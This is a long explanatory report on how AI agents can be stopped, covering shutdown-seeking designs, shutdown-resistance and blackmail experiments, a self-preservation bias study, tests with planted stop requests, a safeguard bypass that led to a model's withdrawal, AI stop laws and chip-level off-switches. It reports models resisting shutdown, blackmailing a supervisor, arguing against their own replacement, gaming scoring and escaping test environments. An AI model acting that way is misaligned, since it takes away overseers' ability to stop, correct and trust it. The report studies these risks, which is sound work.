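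In one proposal, the agent compares its options in two stages. It first checks which options obey the current order, then considers its task only when choosing among those. This way, no amount of unfinished work can outweigh an order to stop. The agent also has no reason to switch itself off when the order is to keep running.

Nobody has shown how to put such a ranking into a working language model. Companies usually train models on examples of people's preferences. If the examples leave out which order was in force, the model learns a fixed preference for running or for stopping, depending on which people preferred more often. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building the ranking in by design instead, but leave the implementation to future work. Their analysis also assumes the agent can't influence the order, so it offers little protection against an agent that discourages its owner from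 giving one. And they assume that the surrounding systems can cope when the agent stops, as a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

### An agent that aims at its own shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown an AI's main goal and useful work its second. Developers would place the off switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could get past. The AI would do its work unless it was capable enough to reach the switch, in which case it would turn itself off.

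*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that shutdown-seeking agents in general are fairly safe but not very useful, because they shut down instead of working. Conitzer's barrier is meant to solve this problem. He expects a well-designed agent to soon give up on the switch and turn to its task.

The harder problems are in the assumptions he needs in order to prove that the idea works. Developers must foresee every dangerous ability and make sure each one gives the AI a way to reach the switch. Abilities must grow gradually, so that no system skips the stage at which it would have switched itself off. The AI must press the switch at once, without first changing the world to make its shutdown more certain. And after such a shutdown, people must stop building stronger systems, which Conitzer doubts they would do. A company whose product keeps turning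 itself off will be tempted to make the switch harder to reach, which defeats the switch's purpose.

Training could also distort the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. Perez gives 97% as the highest rate in the study.

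An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over every other. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight, and the mug seller would naturally write such a rule there.

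Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested whether models would harm someone to avoid a shutdown. In Thorstad's account, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Perez reports blackmail rates of 79 to 96% among leading models. These rates come from a scenario that supplies both a motive and a secret. An agent is unlikely to come across both in ordinary work, so the rates do not measure how often it would blackmail someone there.

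Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *The Shadow Self* and note that such studies depend on a few handwritten scenarios. They generated a larger set in which nobody gives the agent a harmful instruction and no tool malfunctions. In one, an agent summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital and can upload them to an outside service to save time. Another model judged the responses, and people checked its judgments. Risky actions were common across the 21 agents, and safety instructions and filters did not reliably prevent them. But the study covers risky actions in general, such as leaking data, so it is only indirect evidence about shutdown.

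Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for a self-preservation bias that models might not report. They asked 23 models to decide whether a better system should replace an existing one. Each model judged the same facts twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. Across 1,000 scenarios, most models decided by role rather than by the facts more than 40% of the time. They invented drawbacks to switching when they were the existing system and dismissed those drawbacks when they were the successor. The bias was weaker when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the same system. The test measures the advice a model gives, which matters if managers ask an agent whether to replace it, but not whether the agent would obey their decision.

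### Do ambiguous instructions explain the results?

Schlatter and colleagues told the models to solve the problems, then told them they were about to be shut down. In the original version of the experiment, the researchers did not specify whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more, so the models may simply have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the task.

A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which Thorstad describes, supports this explanation. Three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers told them exactly how to comply. They also stopped when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased their resistance if they were trying to preserve themselves. In this experiment, at least, putting the task first explains the resistance much better than a wish to survive.

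This is only partly reassuring for the mug seller. Stop orders are often short and arrive in the middle of a job. If her agent keeps sending emails because it ranks the mailing above her order to stop, the customers still receive them. She also can't be expected to explain in an emergency exactly how a stop order ranks against all her other instructions.

### Tests on newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) removed more of the ambiguity. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing programming work and logged the model's next response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. The recordings came from two standard sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Seven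 models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording made 63,000 tests.

Most models nearly always stopped. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, both from mid-2026, failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three. The study does not cover the newer models both companies have since released.

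The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. In other tests, they hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or database that the agent had to read, and the correct response was to keep working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
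| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who was asking, the models tended to either obey planted requests or ignore some genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for its operator, but it also obeyed most of the planted requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests and almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the signature check available, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on Terminal-Bench. The check came with instructions naming the trusted operator and the available responses, which may explain some of the improvement. A deployer can supply both the check and the instructions.

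Models still sometimes resisted when the authority behind a request was clearer. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. The reason models gave most often there was that the task came first. Some models treated the order to stop as a deadline. After a message that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Models resisted least when they were told that the task had been cancelled, which also suggests that they were trying to finish their work rather than to stay on.

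Some of the measured resistance is probably a misunderstanding. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In 77% of the failures in the tests without a signature check, the model continued the task without refusing or asking for more time. A monitor that looks only for refusals would miss these failures.

These rates are far lower than those in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, but the results are not directly comparable because Schlatter and colleagues gave the models an opportunity to interfere with a shutdown, whereas Biyani and colleagues asked them to stop and recorded one decision. Replying "stop" in a test also does not prove that a deployed agent's program would end and stay off.

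### Do models behave differently when they suspect a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may play along with a scenario it considers fictional. Chen and colleagues found that misbehaviour depended strongly on whether they presented a scenario as real. High blackmail rates and low resistance rates could therefore both be misleading.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, so those tests were easy to recognise. For SWE-chat it was 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. SWE-chat's resistance rate was 1.4%, between the rates for the other two, but it should have been much higher if models complied only because they had noticed the test.

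That is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because the three sets of tests used different interfaces and scoring rules. The judges were also not the models being tested, which might notice different clues. And the researchers had given the models their goals. A model that had acquired a harmful goal during training might have more reason to resist and to hide it.

The experiment also did not test whether agents try to prevent a stop request from being sent. The request always arrived, and the model only had to respond to it. An agent that talked its owner out of ever sending one, perhaps because she had grown attached to it, would have counted as fully compliant.

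## Who may order a stop, and what does stopping cost?

Even if an agent obeys every valid order to stop, somebody has to be entitled to give it. In the mug shop this is simple, because the owner can stop her own agent whenever she likes. It is harder when an agent harms people who have no authority over it, or when the danger lies in a model that thousands of other businesses also use. Someone then has to decide for everybody, and a mistaken stop shuts down work that was doing no harm.

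### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that rules for stopping a machine have to answer four questions: what people can halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies a halt, and whose knowledge counts. For an agent, the stopping points described earlier answer the first question, and law and institutions have to answer the other three.

Anyone who sees danger on an escalator can press the stop button, but in a chemical plant the person who notices the danger often has no authority to act on it. US federal law leaves emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators", and other workers have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Even a federal safety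 inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a court for the order.

Suppose the mug seller's agent malfunctions overnight and floods a small pottery with orders. The potter notices first, but he has no authority over the agent and no way to halt it. The mug seller has both, but she is asleep. The model's provider could cut off her account in seconds, but it has no reason to, since her agent's requests look like any other customer's. Perez thinks existing law works poorly for agents mainly because knowledge, authority and technical means are split among different parties in this way.

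### What forty laws and policies require

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven. He counts a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop.

| Law | Who may or must act | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer, its human overseer and the provider; national authorities and the European Commission | A risk or a breach of the Act | A high-risk system in use; a system's or model's availability on the market |
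| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers; state agencies | A serious incident | The system |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Whoever receives a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or service |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The operator, on a minister's order | A finding that it broke its safety duties | The violation, which may mean the service |
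| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers; regulators | Illegal content; a refusal to correct it | Generation of the content; the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers; regulators | A major security threat; a refusal to correct violations | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider and the business it licenses | The business has disabled labels that identify AI content | That business's use of the system |

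The count of seven out of forty understates how often the law provides for a stop. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which mostly concern users in distress, and excluding them makes the count seven out of 27. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, some of which do provide for a stop. Texas, for example, must suspend or restrict a self-driving vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in safe condition. But an agent that works through email and payment accounts is not part of a regulated trade like this, so any power to stop it must come from the general AI laws. Only three of those, the EU's, Vietnam's and the older Korean act, cover a system in operation.

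### The EU AI Act

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in lending, hiring and education. The mug seller's agent would probably not qualify, but a bank's system for assessing loan applicants would.

Under article 14(4)(e), the provider of the bank's system must build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Under article 26(5), the bank must monitor the system and suspend its use if the bank has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. The bank must also tell the provider or distributor and the national authority. The provider writes the instructions and the bank usually can't inspect the model, so the bank has to judge for itself when to stop, often without the information it needs. No public authority may press the button or order the overseer to do so.

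Articles 79 to 83 give national authorities different powers, over whether a system may stay on the market. If a system breaks the Act's rules and presents a risk, the authority can give the company up to fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and must impose its own ban or restriction if the company does nothing. Once the Commission finds such a national measure justified, every member state has to restrict the system. An authority can also demand action against a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous, or against one with persistent formal faults such as a missing CE mark. Authorities can use these powers on a running system because the Act's definition of a recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. But fifteen working days is a long time for an agent, given that the intrusion at Hugging Face was over in three days.

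Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that most agents run on. The order is formally a request, but a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order could affect the mug seller's agent through its model, even though the agent itself is probably not high-risk.

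Perez finds that the Act sets the order in which companies must inform one another but not the order in which they must act, and doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Responsibility can also fall on the wrong company. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties for that system, even though the original provider may still run the model on its servers and be much better able to stop it.

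The Commission may soon use its powers over general-purpose models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model that customers use but not against the same model in a developer's own tests, where the OpenAI agents escaped.

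### Vietnam, Korea and China

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national one. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall without waiting to see whether the company acts. Systems that were already running have at least a year to comply, but the authority can demand an earlier suspension if it determines that a system could cause serious harm.

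In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to carry out an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a way to shut systems down, so an agency might order a shutdown that nobody can perform. The law also does not specify which agency should act. Korea's newer AI law lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

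China's rules mainly control information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. The 2026 measures, which cover AI that imitates human interaction, come closer to requiring a stop for safety reasons. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records, which most shutdown laws don't require.

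### What company policies leave out

The leading developers' safety policies do not provide for halting a model that is already running, and each developer decides for itself when to delay or withhold a new one. OpenAI's policy commits it to halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level in hacking. According to Perez, it paused the internal uses that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued development. Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had twice interrupted its own work earlier in the year without telling the public at the time, once because a model in training had learned to game its scoring.

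The developers also hold most of the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be good at obscuring evidence, and its remedy is "very high evidentiary standards". Perez replies that even a very high standard of evidence is a poor safeguard against a system that can tamper with the evidence. He would give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings. He would also require European authorities to investigate when a deployer presents credible evidence of danger, and to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. That would help the bank, but the potter, who is neither an evaluator nor a deployer, would still have to persuade someone else to act.

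### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system. A June 2026 executive order sets up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, and New York will do so from January 2027. Neither state's law gives the officials who receive these reports the power to stop a model.

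Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, 2026, to create such a power. Lieu's office published a draft dated ten days earlier, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The draft covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. It would not cover a company that kept a powerful system for its own use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered systems and companies annually.

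Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version.

An emergency order requires a "covered incident", and the draft defines four:

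- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own trained parameters.

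None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply. The government could have replied that the agents were no longer in the test once they reached another company's systems. The draft doesn't resolve this question, but it should, because the best-known escape so far began in a test.

The secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that an incident has occurred. The company would have to notify users where feasible and confirm that it had complied, and the department would check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals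 court within 60 days of the order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

Perez objects that the bill reacts to completed incidents rather than imminent ones. That is true, but three of the four kinds of incident don't require victims, so the secretary could act once a system had hidden something from its monitors, before it hurt anyone. His other objections are stronger. The order would go only to the company operating the system, not to the firms supplying its computing power. It would also have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for switching the system back on.

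### SB 1047 and the other bills

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, its training, and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer would have had to state in advance when it would carry one out and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances the duty would have extended to operators of large computing clusters, whom H.R. 9917 does not cover. But the company would still have decided whether to shut down. Perez identifies H.R. 9917 as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

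Congress has other proposals before it. In September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kennedy, a Republican, planned to require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Senators of both parties expected none of the AI bills then under discussion to advance. Mark Warner, a Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

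*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three broader proposals on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and federal safety standards |
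| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Most of their provisions concern whether a model may be released, which is of limited use once an agent is running. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing a way to stop a running agent. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, although Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its other measures would take 18 months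 to start.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government nevertheless used an export law to get two of the most capable models withdrawn in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

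Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On June 12 the government demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models within 90 minutes.

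A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

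The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the administration. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic for not taking seriously enough the request to fix the problem. A source close to the company replied that the first call had contained no details and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

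Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specifics. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass exposing a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

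Anthropic later tested its claim that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government has published no contrary evidence, so the public record supports the company on this bypass. The government's wider worry is harder to judge from outside. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, note that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

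The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies, and an expert told Reuters that it was using this power for the first time. Other experts pointed out that customers use these models remotely, and that export rules don't cover remote access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review had been needed (S&P Global, 2026).

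The models came back in stages. Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about flaws. The two sides improvised this return, in which each step depended on evidence. Perez points out that laws on stopping AI almost never provide for one.

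### The disruption a stop causes

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using Fable 5. Users lost access to it for nearly three weeks, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. The mug seller could have switched her program to an older model the same evening, but she would then have had to check that the program still handled refunds sensibly, since a different model may make different decisions.

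The order also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to protect computer systems. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Some disruption continued after the stop ended, because the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming.

A hospital or water company that depends on an AI system might have no older model to fall back on. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's electricity and diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of its drinking water. Halting the agent wouldn't restart the plants, and the water supply might take days to recover. He proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments. The American rules he examined require plans for recovering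 from an emergency, but not the ability to work without AI.

Such a duty would also make it easier to order a stop. An official who knows that a hospital can manage without its AI system for a day will be less hesitant to switch the system off.

### Mistaken stops

Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be and how much stopping would cost. Suppose the mug seller suspects that her agent is about to pay $1,000 to a fraudulent supplier, and that closing her shop for the afternoon would cost her $60 in sales. Stopping makes sense if the chance of fraud is above 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. If the only way to stop the agent also closed nine similar shops, the total cost would be $600, and the chance of fraud would have to be above 60%.

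A broad stop therefore needs much stronger evidence than a narrow one, which is a reason to build in narrow stops, such as the power to suspend one account. In June the government wanted to keep foreign users away from the models, and Anthropic had no way to block only them.

The same calculation can support the government's caution. If the feared harm were a million dollars instead of a thousand, a 0.06% chance of it would justify closing all ten shops. If the feared harm were an attack on the banking system, even weak evidence might justify a stop. Anthropic's best reply was that the stop prevented very little, because attackers could get the same help from other models. An independent evaluator with access to the models could have examined this technical claim within days.

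### Political use and concentrated power

An official who can stop a model for safety reasons can also stop it to punish its maker. Reuters reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. The June order could be further retaliation. But officials also had security reasons to distrust Anthropic. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 the government had approved for access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them of ties to China. Without published evidence or an outside review, nobody outside the government can tell how much each motive counted.

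Perez would require an emergency order to state its reasons, set conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the government shows again that the order is necessary. The company could also get a prompt review. H.R. 9917 provides for the review but not the expiry. On the public facts, the bill would probably not have allowed the June order, because a bypass that researchers find in testing is not one of its four incidents. This limit protects companies from orders issued on a pretext, but it would also leave the government without this emergency power if researchers found a dangerous bypass before anyone had used it.

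Very few people took part in the June decision. An executive's remark on a phone call led to a worldwide withdrawal the next day, while the potter would struggle to get any official's attention. Customers abroad lost the models because of a government they could not vote for. Officials don't always need a formal order. Later that month, OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

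Dividing the power to order a stop among several agencies would make abuse harder, but it would also slow down a stop that might be urgent. Perez would give the power to the one agency that oversees the system and limit each order to the dangerous activity. Providers could still withdraw a model from everyone without any order. The mug seller can protect herself by having her program switch to a second provider's model whenever the first stops responding, but then her agent would also keep running if the first provider had cut it off for a good reason.

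## Can an agent be stopped by withdrawing its computing power?

An agent cannot run without compute, meaning processors and server time. The mug seller's agent program needs very little and runs on an ordinary server she rents. The model needs far more and runs in the provider's data centres on AI accelerators, which are expensive chips built for this kind of calculation. If either supply of compute ends, the agent can't take on anything new, even if the model would have disobeyed an order to stop.

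Most proposals for controlling AI through compute focus on training models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, states can keep the best chips from particular buyers, and the number of calculations can be measured. These reasons are weaker for a deployed agent. Training a leading model occupies hundreds or thousands of accelerators, whereas one agent needs only a small share of a few chips' time, too little to identify from an electricity bill.

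People can withdraw compute in four ways. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, and chip licences of this kind are still only a design.

| Means | Who decides | How soon it stops an agent | Narrowest target | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests to the model | The model's provider | Seconds | One customer | Other providers' models, and models people run themselves |
| Closing a cloud account | The hosting or cloud company | Minutes | One customer, with everything on the account | Other cloud companies and privately owned machines |
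| Withholding a chip's licence | Whoever holds the signing keys | Hours or days, when the last licence runs out | A set of chips, with everyone who uses them | Chips without the mechanism |
| Restricting chip sales | A state | Months or years, if at all | A company or a country | Chips already sold |

### Refusing requests and closing accounts

Providers and cloud companies can act quickly because they already suspend customers who don't pay or who break the rules. A state that can give orders to the provider can act almost as quickly, as when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order. The provider can cut off the mug seller's agent without affecting the rest of her business, but a cloud company that closes her account also takes down whatever else she keeps there, perhaps including her website and order records.

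Identifying which account to close is harder. Cloud companies record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. Ansari reports that software trained on such data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The software is also designed to detect training, whereas a harmful agent may run on a server that looks like any small firm's. The cloud company therefore usually needs a report from outside, and victims may not know where to send one, as happened at Hugging Face.

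Closing an account also affects only one company's machines. The customer can move to another cloud company, possibly in a country with looser rules, or buy a computer. Perez proposes an emergency legal power to order infrastructure suppliers to interrupt service, which would help when an agent's operator is unwilling to act or can't be found. But officials would still have to work out which supplier to contact.

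### Customer checks for cloud companies

A cloud company can check who its customers are to make it harder for a banned customer to return. Banks run such checks under "know your customer" rules. According to Ansari, checks on compute customers would cover their identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose.

US rules on this are patchy. A 2023 executive order imposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The newest rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Since November 19, suppliers of advanced chips to an overseas data centre have needed a licence if they know it will rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Exporters and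 data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, counted across linked data centres (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. That suits a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training powerful models on rented chips, but an agent running on one rented machine is far below the threshold.

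IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes an even milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June. The bill would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Neither measure requires an American hosting company to find out who is behind a small account like the mug seller's.

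Even strict checks would have limited value against agents. The mug seller would pass with her own passport, and her agent would then run on her account. The check would help afterwards, because investigators would know whom to contact. It would also hinder an agent that tried to open an account on its own, although the agent might use somebody else's identity. Ansari points out that a customer rejected by one company can split the work among several others.

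### A chip licence that expires

A chip in an unknown building, shielded and disconnected from the internet, can't receive an "off" signal. The alternative is to make chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must hold down.

Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed an early version in a January 2024 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Manufacturers would update the firmware, the chip's built-in software, so that an exported chip needed an operating licence linked to the terms of its export licence. This could be ready soon, but an attacker might need to defeat only one security component.

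Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the lock into the circuits instead. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", and each block would control some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition. The licence works like this:

1. When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its operation.
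2. Each block generates a long random number. The chip's owner sends these numbers to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with a secret digital key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which is hardwired into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
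5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops working until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, because the block requires a signature on a different number each time.

The authoriser stops a chip by not renewing its licence, which is slow because the chip can keep running until its current allowance is used up. If the authoriser grants a day's allowance at eight in the morning and learns of a dangerous agent at nine, the agent may have another 23 hours. The allowance could last even longer if the chip stays on but idle for part of the day, because it counts operations, not hours. Shorter licences would stop agents sooner, but a brief network failure would then stop lawful users too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for restoring a connection, but an intrusion like the one at Hugging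 Face could be over before such a licence ran out.

Withholding chip licences also cannot target a single agent, because the blocks count operations without recording what they are for. A provider's accelerators serve many customers at once, so doing so to stop the mug seller's agent would cut off everyone else whose requests those chips were handling. Chip licences make more sense for stolen or smuggled chips, or for a data centre whose operator refuses to cooperate, because in those cases nobody will close an account on request.

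#### Tampering and older chips

Petrie's design guards against tampering by repeating the block many times, so that an attacker has to disable most of the copies without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The design can also mix blocks that use different kinds of cryptography, in case somebody breaks one kind.

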